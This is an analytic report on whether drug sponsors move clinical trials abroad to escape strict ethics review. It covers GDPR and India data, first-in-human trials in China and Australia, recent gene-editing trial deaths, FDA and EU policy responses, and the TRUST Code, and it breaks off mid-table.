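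Covid is a further problem, because the pandemic covers almost half of the period after the law. Yom-Tov and Ofran repeated the analysis without Covid trials, but this removes only part of the effect, since hospitals in Europe and the United States also postponed many trials for other diseases. Their search may have missed some Covid trials because it used the terms "COVID-19" and "SARS-COV-19", while the virus is called SARS-CoV-2.

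The pattern across countries doesn't fit the GDPR explanation very well either. Among countries with data protection rules, trials fell most in Japan, South Korea, Finland, the Netherlands and Israel. But Japan, South Korea and Israel had not adopted the GDPR. Yom-Tov and Ofran grouped them with the EU because the EU considers their protections adequate. When they separated the two groups, trials fell in the countries with "adequate" rules and only levelled off in the countries that applied the GDPR. If the GDPR had driven trials away, one would expect a larger fall in the countries that applied it.

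The correlation with civil liberties could also have other explanations. Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt had the largest increases, and several of these places have growing universities that may have started or registered more research of their own. Companies' trials grew by 18% in countries without the rules, while trials of treatments as a whole grew by 28%. If both figures cover the same period, other sponsors' trials must have grown faster than companies' trials, which would be surprising if companies were leading a move out of Europe.

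Even if Yom-Tov and Ofran are right, they have found an effect of privacy law. A company might move a trial to avoid the paperwork for sharing patients' records, even though any European ethics committee would approve the trial. That would be regulatory arbitrage, but it would be little evidence that companies avoid committees that protect participants from dangerous drugs.

### Review times and investment in Europe

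Ippoliti's *Economic Efficiency of Countries' Clinical Review Processes and Competitiveness on the Market* found that European countries attract more trials when their ethics review systems let trials start sooner. Because EU countries share minimum standards for trials, differences in waiting times there are more likely to reflect efficiency than strictness. Some of the faster committees may still have been more lenient.

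A study of investment, *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment* (Ahlering, 2004), reached a different result. It examined where 20 of the largest drug companies employed people in 19 rich countries in 1999. The time a country took to approve a drug for sale ranged from 10 months in Denmark to 54 in Portugal, but had no significant effect on the companies' investment. Population had the strongest effect.

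Ahlering also interviewed executives and industry experts, who often described approval as a fixed cost of entering a market. Some said that a respected regulator could even attract investment, because its approval gives a product credibility. Others cared a great deal about delays. One executive called approval times "extremely important" to investment, and another carried a card in her wallet listing each country's approval times.

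This null result is weak evidence about trials. Ahlering counted all of a company's employees, including sales and factory staff, and looked at permission to sell a drug, which comes after the trials. She also tried to separate the effects of 11 country characteristics using only 19 countries, so she could easily have missed a real effect. Her sample included no poor countries.

Price controls, another kind of regulation, do seem to influence where companies invest, but researchers disagree about the direction. Ahlering found that companies employed more people in countries with more price controls, apparently because some governments offered better prices in return for investment. Koenig and Macgarvie (2011), in *Regulatory policy and the location of bio-pharmaceutical foreign direct investment in Europe*, studied 527 new investments in 27 European countries and found that price controls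 discouraged them. Their evidence is probably better because they looked at new decisions, while Ahlering's employment figures reflect choices made over decades. But price controls reduce what a company can earn from a drug, so we can't infer from either study how companies would react to stricter ethics committees.

### India before and after 2013

India is a useful case because its government first relaxed the rules for trials and later tightened them. Haeussler and Rake say it relaxed them in the hope of turning its drug industry into an "innovative leader". By their count, India had about 9 trials in 2002 and just over 100 in 2006. The number then stayed near 130 a year and slipped to 119 in 2012, so growth had stopped several years before the government tightened the rules in 2013. Even without the tightening, the number of trials would probably have stayed flat or fallen slightly.

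Marouf and Esplin cite a 93% fall in trials after the new rules on compensation and consent. The fall has at least three possible explanations, of which regulatory arbitrage is the most obvious.

Sponsors may have left because they did not want to pay injured participants or record how they obtained consent. Or they may have accepted these duties in principle but left because they could not predict how long approval would take or how much compensation they might owe. Shankar and Phadke, lawyers in India, favour the second explanation and say foreign sponsors saw the country as uncertain and complicated. The regulator may also have approved fewer trials because it was slow or cautious, which could have happened even if every sponsor wanted to stay.

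The *New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules* of 2019 help distinguish between these explanations. They set deadlines for decisions and a formula for compensation, so a sponsor could estimate its costs in advance, but they kept the sponsor's duties to treat and compensate injured participants. Many sponsors should therefore have come back after 2019 if they had left because of uncertainty, whereas most should have stayed away if they had left to avoid the duties themselves.

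Shankar and Phadke describe the fall as temporary and cite a report that India's trial industry grew by 80% a year between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, the industry would have become almost 19 times as large in five years, which is hard to believe. The figure may refer to revenue, or to growth over the whole period. Any recovery would support the explanation based on uncertainty, but confirming one would require yearly counts of foreign companies' trials.

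A better test would follow individual companies. Researchers could identify multinational trials with planned sites in India in 2013 and find out where the companies moved those sites. If most went to countries without compensation rules, that would be good evidence of regulatory arbitrage. The evidence would be much weaker if they went to Poland and South Korea. Researchers could also compare foreign companies with Indian ones, which faced the same rules but couldn't leave as easily.

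Some stricter rules may even attract sponsors. A foreign company can't hold permission for a trial in India directly, so it usually relies on an Indian contract research organisation. Until 2025 the law did not clearly define these firms' responsibilities, which worried foreign sponsors. Making the firms directly accountable to the regulator protects participants and reassures the companies that hire them.

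India's latest changes may produce clearer evidence. According to ClinRegs' *India Profile Updated*, the regulator issued guidance in May 2026 on submitting an application to the regulator and an ethics committee at the same time, which saves time without removing either review. Another change, in force since April, lets companies notify the regulator instead of asking permission before certain studies of how the body absorbs drugs made for export (bioequivalence and bioavailability studies). This also saves time, but it removes a decision by the regulator. If the second change attracts many more foreign studies than the first, that would suggest sponsors want fewer checks as well as shorter waits. The comparison would be imperfect because the two changes apply to different kinds of study.

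### How strong is the case for regulatory arbitrage?

There is a fairly good case that sponsors move trials for regulatory arbitrage, if that includes choosing a country for its quicker decisions. Ippoliti's results and those of Jia and colleagues support this, and companies have an obvious reason to care about speed, since a patent keeps running while a drug waits for review. The size of the effect is much less certain, as the disagreement over China shows.

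There is no good statistical evidence that many sponsors look for reviewers who protect participants less, partly because nobody has tested the claim properly. The studies of trial numbers also describe what most trials do, while ethics dumping may involve only a few. Suppose 5,000 trials begin in a country each year, and 50 are there because a stricter committee would have refused them. Those 50 are 1% of the total, which is less than the normal variation from year to year. They could do serious harm, but no study described here could detect them.

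Registries are a particularly poor place to look for such trials, because a researcher who wants to avoid an ethics committee has little reason to publish the plan in advance. William Halford's herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts, for example, became public only through journalists' reporting.

Sponsors also probably differ in how tempted they are to seek weak review. A large company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must show the FDA its results. The FDA accepts foreign data only from well-controlled trials that meet good clinical practice, so a company that chooses a careless committee risks wasting an expensive phase 3 trial. It has less to lose in a small early test that only helps it decide whether to continue with a drug. A researcher who never plans to seek approval may have nothing to lose. The most worrying regulatory arbitrage is therefore more likely in first tests on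 people, and among sponsors who do not need a strict regulator to accept their results.

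## Why do first tests in people now go to China and Australia?

Companies can usually start a first-in-human trial sooner and more cheaply in China or Australia than in the United States. China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the United States' share in 2021, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Hilary Marston, a former chief medical officer of the FDA, told an industry conference, "no question that we're losing Phase 1 trials" (BioSpace, *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*).

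Foreign companies, many of them small, bring drugs they invented elsewhere to Australia for their first tests in people. In China, most of these trials test Chinese companies' own drugs. A Western company often becomes involved only afterwards, when it buys the rights to a drug that doctors in China have already given to patients. The Western company has not moved a trial abroad in that case, but it still gains from the speed of the Chinese system and may later send the results to the FDA.

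### What a company must do in each country

Suppose a small American company has invented an antibody for lupus and wants to give it to 40 healthy volunteers.

In the United States, the company first tests the antibody in the laboratory and in animals to find out which doses are toxic and choose a safe starting dose. It usually asks the FDA for advice at a "pre-IND" meeting. Then it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and the protocol. The FDA has 30 days to object. If its reviewers think the risk is unreasonable, they put the trial on hold until the company fixes the problem. Otherwise, the trial may begin once an institutional review board has also approved it.

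In Australia, a company can start trials of most drugs without permission from the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The company appoints an Australian sponsor, who is legally responsible for the trial there, and sends the protocol and the animal data to a human research ethics committee. The committee judges the science and the ethics, often with advice from a toxicologist, and commonly takes four to eight weeks. Once the committee and the clinic have approved the trial, the sponsor notifies the TGA and pays a small fee. The TGA does not assess the data before the trial starts, but it can inspect the trial and stop it. Some high-risk products, such as certain cell therapies, normally need TGA approval first.

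China has two routes to starting a first trial in people. A company that wants to sell its drug there applies to the national drug regulator, which can let a trial begin by not objecting within a set time. Reforms since 2018 have cut this process from years to months and then to weeks, according to Bollyky's testimony to Congress for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, 2026).

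The other Chinese route is the investigator-initiated trial, in which a doctor at a major hospital tests a new treatment after the hospital's scientific reviewers and ethics committee approve it. The national drug regulator does not have to approve it. A company can supply the treatment and use the results to decide whether to continue developing it or to interest a foreign buyer. Doctors in other countries start trials too, but an American doctor normally has to file an IND to test an unapproved drug. The number of investigator-initiated trials in China grew 11-fold between 2015 and 2023, to more than 1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene-editing trial draws fire* (2026).

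| Route | Who examines the animal data before the trial | What the national drug regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| US IND | FDA and ethics committee | Can object within 30 days |
| Australian notification | Ethics committee | Receives a notice and can stop the trial later |
| Chinese company trial | National regulator and ethics committee | Can object within 60 days, or sooner for some drugs |
| Chinese investigator-initiated trial | The hospital's scientific reviewers and ethics committee | Does not have to approve the trial |

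### Where the time and money go

Phase 1 trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States and nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Bollyky puts the difference higher, with early trials in China three to five times faster and costing a third to a half as much. Both estimates come from people arguing for reform, and the FDA compares an upper limit for the United States with what looks like a typical time for China. National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* also describes the two years as the time needed to start a trial, not to complete one.

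The FDA's 30-day review is a small part of the delay. Companies spend much longer preparing for it. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* puts the average time between the pre-IND meeting and the application at more than a year. The FDA admits that its guidance is partly to blame, because the guidance was not written for phase 1 trials and companies that fear a hold send in more data than the agency needs. After the FDA agrees, the sponsor still has to negotiate contracts with hospitals, wait for the ethics committee and find volunteers. Harpreet Singh, a former head of a cancer division at the FDA, told BioSpace that most of the delay in early trials occurs at the hospitals.

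Delay is especially costly for small companies. A company with $20 million that spends $1 million a month will use up 60% of its money during a one-year wait, before it knows whether its drug is safe in people. If it can get results from 40 volunteers a year earlier, it can raise more money or sell the drug before it runs out of cash.

Australia has also refunded up to 43.5% of research spending to companies with a turnover below A$20 million. A company that spends A$2 million on a trial there could get A$870,000 back. That gives even a company that doesn't mind how strict the review is a good reason to choose Australia.

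### Is Australia's lighter review less safe?

Supporters of the Australian system often say its safety record is no worse than that of countries where the regulator reviews every first-in-human trial. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak, because nobody seems to have made a good comparison of serious injuries per volunteer under the two systems.

National regulators had approved the two best-known first-in-human trials that ended in disaster, which suggests that approval alone doesn't make a trial safe. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an antibody called TGN1412. In Rennes, France, a volunteer died in 2016 after taking an experimental painkiller. These cases don't show that regulators' reviews are useless, because nobody hears about the volunteers who would have been hurt in a trial that a regulator stopped.

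Serious harm to healthy volunteers is also too rare for a simple comparison between countries. Suppose it happens to one volunteer in 10,000 in the United States and two in 10,000 in Australia. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 235,000 volunteers in each country, or almost 6,000 trials of 40 people. Australia could therefore have twice the risk and still go many years without a scandal. The drugs and participants differ too. A country that mostly tests ordinary drugs on healthy students will have fewer deaths than one that tests gene therapies on very sick children, regardless of how good its ethics committees are.

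There are some reasons to expect Australia to protect trial participants well. Its ethics committees are used to first-in-human trials, and most sponsors want data that the FDA or European regulators will later accept. Bollyky, who is worried about trials in China, recommends parts of the Australian system to Congress because it combines compulsory ethics approval with a regulator that can inspect trials and intervene.

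However, an ethics committee can't do everything that the FDA does. FDA reviewers see confidential applications from many companies. If three other companies have dropped similar antibodies because monkeys developed heart damage, the FDA may know this and the committee may not. A sponsor in Australia can also choose which committee to apply to, so it may be able to avoid a demanding one.

Researchers could run a better test without waiting for injuries. They could take old applications that the FDA put on hold because of a danger to volunteers, mix them with ordinary ones, remove the names, and send them to Australian ethics committees. If the committees noticed nearly all the dangers, a notification system would lose little by leaving out the regulator.

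### How foreign results reach the FDA

A US regulation, 21 CFR 312.120, sets out when the FDA will accept results from a foreign trial that had no IND. The trial must have followed good clinical practice (GCP). An independent ethics committee must have approved it before it began and kept it under review, and the investigators must have obtained and documented each participant's informed consent. The FDA must be able to inspect the site to check the data if it thinks this is necessary. The sponsor must describe the investigators, the facilities and how it monitored the trial, according to Foley Hoag's *When FDA Oversees Trials Overseas* (2026).

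Before 2008, the FDA already accepted data from foreign trials that followed the Declaration of Helsinki. A 2008 amendment replaced the Declaration with Good Clinical Practice (GCP). Bollyky's claim that the amendment allowed the FDA to accept such data slightly overstates the change.

A company can cite a small trial in China as evidence that a larger American trial would be safe, or include foreign results in an application to sell the drug. If it relies on foreign data alone for approval, a separate rule requires it to show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

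The FDA may learn about a foreign trial only after it is over. If the lupus company gives its antibody to volunteers in Shanghai between January and September and files its first IND the following March, the FDA can examine the consent forms, send an inspector and reject the results, but it is too late to change the dose or warn the volunteers. If the antibody fails and the company never files an IND, the FDA may never hear of the trial. A company can prevent this by voluntarily running a foreign trial under an IND, but it then loses much of the time it went abroad to save.

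The FDA rarely inspects trials in China. Bollyky cites a study of the 2,732 good clinical practice inspections that the FDA carried out between January 2016 and 20 July 2023. Of these, 2,541 (93%) were in the United States and 20 (0.7%) were in China, fewer than three a year. The FDA inspected more trials in Japan and in Europe than in China.

This count gives China's share of inspections, whereas the inspector general's 2010 finding was that the FDA visited 0.7% of foreign sites. To work out the chance that a given Chinese site was inspected, we would need to know how many Chinese sites contributed data. These inspections also concerned applications to sell a drug, and many first-in-human trials never lead to an application, so the count probably overstates how often early trials in China are inspected.

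The FDA can inspect trials in China, though. Before it approved the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025, the agency inspected three investigators from a phase 2 trial that took place entirely in China, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*.

### Three deaths in Chinese trials

In July 2026 the journal Science and the website Retraction Watch revealed that a six-year-old girl had died in a gene-editing trial at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare genetic condition that affects development but did not threaten her life. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that the university whose medical school ran the research had opened an investigation. The city authorities then investigated too and published their findings on 13 November.

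City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reports that the family approached the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong in July 2023, hoping for a treatment designed for their daughter. The hospital's ethics committee approved the trial on 2 January 2025, although the safety evidence was insufficient and the committee had not received some documents it had asked for. A safety report on monkeys was finished in February, but Qiu's team did not promptly tell the doctor leading the trial about its findings. The girl received the injection on 24 March and died a week later of thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots form in small blood vessels and damage the organs.

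The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not prominently warn of death. The parents had also paid 5.3 million yuan, which covered much of the research, and members of the team received a further 1.06 million yuan in money and gifts. Such payments may make it hard for researchers to tell a family that the treatment is not ready, and for parents to withdraw.

The team published its animal research in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning the death. Before the story became public, the hospital had paid a fine of about US$3,600 and the doctor in charge had received verbal counselling, according to The Straits Times. After the investigation, the authorities dismissed Qiu and a colleague, barred both from government research projects for five years, and demoted or disciplined several others.

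A national review would probably at least have delayed this trial, since a regulator would normally want to see the monkey results before agreeing to it. But the local committee also failed by its own standards, because it approved the trial knowing that documents were missing.

The second death is harder to blame on weak review. In August 2025 a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, died after receiving a gene-editing treatment from HuidaGene, a Shanghai company. He had a severe immune reaction to a high dose of the virus that carries the treatment into cells. Bloomberg's *Child died in Chinese biotech firm's gene editing trial* reports that high doses of such viruses have also killed patients in other countries, including boys with the same disease. In 2022 Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old American, died in a similar way after a custom-made treatment that the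 FDA had allowed.

Those two cases differ most clearly in how soon the deaths were announced. The charity behind Horgan's treatment announced his death within weeks. HuidaGene announced the boy's death a year later, on 5 August 2026, after an investigation by the news site STAT. The company says it reported the death through the hospital's ethics process on time and submitted its analysis to a journal in January. The journal Cell published the findings on 26 October. A peer-reviewed analysis is valuable, but other doctors using similar viruses needed the warning much sooner.

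Four days after HuidaGene's statement, another Chinese company, RiboX, reported the death of a patient with systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage the organs. The patient had received a treatment meant to reprogram immune cells inside the body. RiboX said the patient had "significant pre-existing medical conditions", according to BioSpace's *Lawmakers urge FDA to enact new China policies* (2026). Too little information is public to judge what caused the death.

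Three deaths among more than a thousand trials a year, many of them in seriously ill patients, do not show that Chinese trials are unusually dangerous. But the true number of deaths may be higher. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, the science writer Jane Qiu (2026) reports that several researchers told her Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose adverse events. The founder of a patients' organisation, speaking anonymously, said she had come across other trials with unreported deaths.

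In all three cases, Chinese researchers or companies ran the trials in their own country, and there is no sign that a foreign sponsor moved them there, so none of the cases is ethics dumping in the usual sense. They matter for foreign sponsors because anyone who licenses a treatment from China, or goes there because this route is fast, depends on the same hospital committees.

### How Washington reacted

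Some American politicians wanted to restrict Chinese data before these deaths became public. On 29 April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the FDA's budget, approved a report meant to stop the agency from considering clinical data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of an IND. The restriction is only in the report, not in the bill, so it would not be legally binding even if the bill passed, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). It also does not cover applications to sell a drug.

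A sensible version of the proposed ban would have to stop companies from using Chinese results to show that a drug is safe, but still let the FDA take account of any harm found in those trials. A sponsor that files an IND must summarise what has already happened to people who took the drug, wherever they live. If a patient in Shanghai had died of liver failure, the FDA would certainly want to consider it.

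On 20 August two Republican members of the House, John Moolenaar and Ben Cline, wrote to the acting head of the FDA about the three deaths. They asked the agency to reject Chinese data unless it had inspected the trial site in person within the previous twelve months. They also asked it to assess how far American drug development relies on Chinese data. The FDA carries out fewer than three such inspections a year, so the first request would nearly ban Chinese data unless the agency hired many more inspectors and China let them in.

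The FDA took a milder position. In its *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, published on 2 September 2026, four senior officials wrote that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without warning, and that some host countries may not be able to supervise trials to American standards. They promised more inspections, including of phase 1 trials, and said the agency would publish more of what inspectors find and report when it could not get access to a site. BioSpace quoted them as saying that companies relying on data from places the FDA has been unable to inspect should "think again".

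The officials did not name China and denied that the policy was protectionist. But the agency has a second motive, which is to bring early trials back to the United States. A senior official told BioSpace that companies should not be able to "cut corners" by going abroad, or even think they could. The official also said that the FDA had already added inspectors at its China office.

The officials announced no new legal requirement, but they may still change what companies do, because a company that hopes to sell a drug in the United States has a lot to lose if the FDA rejects its first trial. The policy would not have helped the girl in Shanghai, whose doctors were developing a treatment for one patient.

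### How China reacted

Chinese authorities had begun to tighten the rules before the scandal. New regulations limit trials of advanced therapies to top hospitals, set stricter manufacturing standards and raise penalties, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*. They took effect in May, though an earlier article in the same newspaper gives June. The regulations also ban hospitals from charging patients for clinical research, which is directly relevant to arrangements like the one at Xinhua Hospital. Shanghai has since started a special round of inspections.

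Xu Anlong, a dean at Sun Yat-sen University's institute in Hong Kong, described the change as a move from "wild growth" to "regulated prosperity". Jane Qiu, who has reported on research ethics in China for two decades, is less hopeful. She describes a history of scandals going back to unproven stem-cell treatments in the 2000s, and argues that regulation alone will not solve the problem.

China also adopted a shorter GCP standard on 1 September that incorporates the current international guideline in full. National Law Review's *China on the Move* (2026) reports that four government agencies issued it jointly, compared with two for the 2020 version, and that the new arrangement embeds the health authority's jurisdiction over hospital ethics committees. GCP mainly governs trials whose results will go to a regulator, so the rules on hospitals and fees probably matter more for investigator-initiated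 trials.

### The United States and Europe ease their own rules

The American government is looking harder at foreign data, but it is also trying to make trials at home faster. On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms that it hopes will cut the time from finding a drug to testing it in people. The FDA thinks changes to phase 1 alone could save 6 to 12 months.

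The main experiment is a pilot scheme for first-in-human trials. The FDA (2026) announced its final design on 15 September. Each company works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research organisation, which advises it on what the application should contain. The FDA reviews each part of the application as soon as it is ready. If the animal data are ready in March and the manufacturing data in August, for example, the FDA can raise a problem with the animal data in April, when the company still has time to fix it. The agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

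Some proposals go further. The House committee that wanted to exclude Chinese data also asked the FDA to study a notification scheme like Australia's, according to the BioSpace opinion article *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* (2026). Bollyky would allow notification only for well-understood types of drug and for trials that add little risk. The FDA has separately asked Congress for a faster IND route.

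The FDA has also proposed halving the fee for an application to sell a drug, a saving of about $2.3 million, if the company runs at least one phase 1 trial anchored in the United States and starts it after 1 October 2027. The discount is worth much less than that when the company is choosing a country, because the fee is due years after phase 1 and most drugs never get that far. If one in ten does, the discount is worth an average of about $230,000 per drug. A small company could get several times as much from Australia's tax refund, and sooner.

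Europe is competing as well. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the maximum time for authorising a trial run in several EU countries from 106 days to 75. The countries would coordinate their reviews more closely so that sponsors spend less time answering similar questions from each one.

### Faster review or fewer checks?

Some of these reforms would save time without requiring participants to accept more risk. Rolling review mainly removes waiting, because the FDA still looks at the same evidence and can still put the trial on hold. Letting an ethics committee work at the same time as the regulator also reduces waiting. Hospitals could prepare standard contracts in advance. Bollyky mentions Norway, where a national service helps sponsors find suitable hospitals and reach the central ethics committees.

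Asking for less data is more debatable. If vague guidance leads companies to send the FDA 500 pages that nobody needs, clearer guidance helps everyone. But if the agency drops an animal study that sometimes reveals a danger, volunteers bear the extra risk. Deciding whether to drop a requirement would mean checking how often it has led reviewers to change or stop a trial.

The research institutions in the pilot may not be fully independent. A contract research organisation is paid by drug companies, so it has a reason to keep them happy. This matters little while it only gives advice and FDA staff make the decision. But the FDA has said that the pilot could lead to a formal system of accredited institutions. If FDA reviewers later relied on these institutions' judgement to save time, companies would have an incentive to choose the most lenient one.

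A notification scheme would remove the FDA's check, so safety would depend on how well ethics committees did the work of its reviewers. Australian committees have had decades to build this expertise. American boards have worked alongside the FDA and could leave much of the toxicology to it, so copying Australia's rule without its committees could give worse protection than Australia has. A limited pilot, with drugs similar to ones already tested in many people, would be a reasonable way to test whether American boards can do this work. The FDA could review the same applications in parallel, without delaying the trials, and count how often it would have objected.

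Any of these changes could also go wrong if the FDA has too few staff. China sped up its reviews largely by hiring hundreds of reviewers. According to Bollyky, the FDA's drug centre has 18% fewer staff than at the start of the 2025 fiscal year and its biologics centre has 16% fewer, although hiring has resumed. The agency is promising both faster reviews at home and more inspections abroad. With fewer staff, it may meet its deadlines by reviewing applications less carefully.

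Competition between countries does not always weaken protection. A host government gains jobs and investment from a trial, while injured volunteers are few and often silent, so it has some reason to relax its rules. But it also wants foreign regulators to accept data from its trials, which is one reason China punished the falsification of results and adopted international standards. As with sponsors, the need for acceptable data puts much less pressure on a government over a small first test than over a large trial that supports an application to sell a drug.

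## What has the European Union done to stop the export of research it would refuse at home?

The European Union has acted mainly through its research grants. Scientists who want EU money for work outside the Union must confirm that at least one EU country would have allowed it, and they can lose the grant if the work is unethical. The EU also paid for the TRUST Code, a short set of rules for research in poorer countries. A drug company that pays for its own trials doesn't have to follow the grant rules or the code. EU medicines law covers its foreign trials only if the company uses the results to seek approval in Europe.

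### How the EU reviews a grant application

The EU's current research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. Its ethics rules are in Articles 18 and 19 of the programme's regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025).

Suppose a Dutch university applies for a grant to test a malaria drug on 300 children in Mali. It first completes an ethics checklist, which includes sections on research with humans, personal data and non-EU countries. The non-EU section applies if any of the work takes place outside the EU, if participants or resources come from outside it, or if researchers import or export material. UPC's *Non-EU countries*, guidance on a Catalan university's website, warns applicants that such work may exploit local people or resources, or may involve research that the EU prohibits.

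Because the malaria trial raises several of these issues, the university must also write a self-assessment explaining how it will deal with each one. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) suggests appointing an ethics adviser or advisory board for complex projects, such as those involving children from developing countries. If some of the parents can't read, the researchers may accept spoken consent, but they must have an independent witness and keep formal records of the consent, which Pfizer did not have in Kano.

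Ethics experts help the Commission screen proposals, and proposals that raise serious or complex ethical issues go on to a fuller assessment. The university must also get every approval it needs from national and local ethics committees before the relevant work starts, and show the documents to the Commission on request.

Once the trial is running, the Commission can carry out ethics checks. The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so the university's promises can be legally binding. If it promised to explain the trial in Bambara, a local language, but gave parents a form in French, it may have broken its contract. Karatzas showed in his presentation that the standard agreement also requires projects to meet "the highest ethical standards".

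The Commission must reject a proposal or end a project if it finds the work ethically unacceptable. For lesser breaches, it can reduce the grant. These are serious penalties for a university, and few ethics committees can impose anything comparable.

But the process relies heavily on what applicants write about themselves. A team that doesn't realise its study could expose participants to the police probably won't mention the risk, and experts reading the proposal in Europe may not notice it either. Ethics checks during a project happen only "if appropriate", so the Commission may never find out whether researchers in Mali did what they promised.

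### What the EU will not pay for

Three kinds of research can't receive Horizon money anywhere: cloning humans for reproduction, making genetic changes that people could pass on to their children (except when treating cancer of the testes or ovaries), and creating human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells.

Other limits depend on the laws of the EU's 27 member countries, called Member States. The EU won't fund research in a Member State that forbids it, and it won't fund research that every Member State forbids, wherever it takes place. Applicants planning work outside the EU must also confirm that "the same activities would have been allowed in a Member State".

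This confirmation is the EU's most direct rule against ethics dumping, but it is weaker than it may seem because a single permissive Member State is enough to satisfy it. Suppose 26 Member States forbid a risky kind of dosing study and one allows it. A university in one of the 26 could not use a Horizon grant to run the study at home, but it could use the same grant to run it in Kenya, if Kenya agreed, and truthfully confirm that a Member State would have allowed it. The rule stops the export only of research that every Member State forbids, while ethics dumping usually involves research that the researcher's own country would refuse.

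The meaning of "allowed" is also unclear. Hardly any country has a law against giving volunteers a particular dose of an arthritis drug. An ethics committee would decide, and committees in the same country may disagree. The applicant doesn't have to submit the protocol to a European committee, so the confirmation may be little more than a guess.

Finally, the regulation doesn't explain how to allow for different circumstances. A French committee would not approve a trial in Paris that left pregnant women with HIV untreated, but it might have approved a short course of zidovudine in a rural clinic that could not deliver anything better. An applicant could reach opposite answers depending on whether "the same activities" include local conditions.

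### Proposed rules for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out the next research programme, which would start in 2028 with a budget of about €175 billion. Member States' governments have been negotiating their own version, and the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) contains a text dated 24 June 2026. Its article on ethics is almost the same as the one in the Commission's original, which is available in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)543*. The European Parliament also has to agree before the regulation becomes law.

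The proposal would write the TRUST Code into EU law for the first time, but it would drop some of the current safeguards:

| Rule | Current regulation | Council text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a Member State would have allowed the work | All projects with work outside the EU | Only in funding rounds that the Commission selects |
| Confirm compliance with the TRUST Code | Not in the regulation | Only in funding rounds that the Commission selects |
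| Screen proposals for ethics issues | Required | Not in the ethics article |
| Reject or end projects that are ethically unacceptable | Required | Not in the ethics article |

The Commission would make this selection in its work programmes, which set out what research it wants to fund. It could include very few funding rounds, or it could include every round that might involve people or animals abroad, and applicants would then notice little difference. The Council's text still allows extra time for grants that need an ethics assessment, so the Council presumably expects assessments to continue.

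The change may simply be meant to reduce paperwork, one of the programme's stated aims. But the Council's text provides for rejecting or ending projects that break the rules on research security, such as those against the unauthorised transfer of technology. An equivalent sentence about ethics would be easy to add. Without it, the Commission might have to rely on general contract law or financial rules to stop a project that exploits its participants.

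### How the TRUST Code was written

The TRUST project (2015 to 2018) grew out of the European Commission's call for proposals on ethics dumping. The project cost €2.65 million, of which the EU paid €2.14 million, according to the Commission's *A global code of conduct to counter ethics dumping*. Doris Schroeder, an ethicist at the University of Central Lancashire in England, led the 13 partner organisations.

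The team began by holding a competition for case studies, with prizes of up to €2,000, and discussing more than 50 Indian cases at a workshop in Mumbai. From these and other consultations it drew up a list of 88 risks, then checked whether existing guidelines dealt with each one. An older statement on research integrity covered the failure to credit local scientists, for example, but the team found no good guidance on managing biological hazards in countries with weak rules.

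*Promoting equity and preventing exploitation in international research* (Cook, Chatfield and Schroeder) describes a case that helps explain why TRUST worked with the San, an indigenous people of southern Africa. In 2010 an international team published a study in *Nature* that included the genomes of four San elders, none of whom could read. The supplementary material contained details that San leaders considered private and insulting, and the team had not asked the San's representative organisations for permission. When the leaders asked about consent, the researchers replied that they had video recordings and the approval of ethics committees in three countries, but refused to give further details.

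Individual consent, even if valid, was not enough in this case, because a genome also reveals things about relatives who never agreed to take part. With support from TRUST, the San issued the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017, the first such code by an indigenous people in Africa. In it, they ask researchers for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. They also ask researchers to show San leaders the proposal before the research begins. The code is not a law, so it works only if San communities refuse to cooperate with researchers who ignore it. It also gives leaders considerable influence over studies that individual San might want to join.

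Sex workers from Majengo, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, also advised TRUST. The project reached them through a Kenyan organisation whose health programme serves about 33,000 sex workers in the city. The team did not publish the advisers' names because sex work is illegal in Kenya, but a former sex worker later presented her community's demands at the European Parliament.

Four people then drafted the Code, two representing richer countries and two poorer ones. Schroeder's first version had 20 articles and the final one has 23. A veterinary scientist suggested the article on protecting participants from stigma and prosecution. The drafters sent the text to the other partners and to outside research funders and companies for comment. TRUST (2018) thanks Sanofi, Roche, Novartis, GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim for their input.

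### What the Code requires of a trial

The Code groups its articles under four values: fairness, respect, care and honesty. Several articles address problems that arose in earlier trials:

| Value and article | What researchers should do | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, Article 1 | Study something relevant to the place where the research happens | Discovery Laboratories' planned trial of a lung drug in Latin America |
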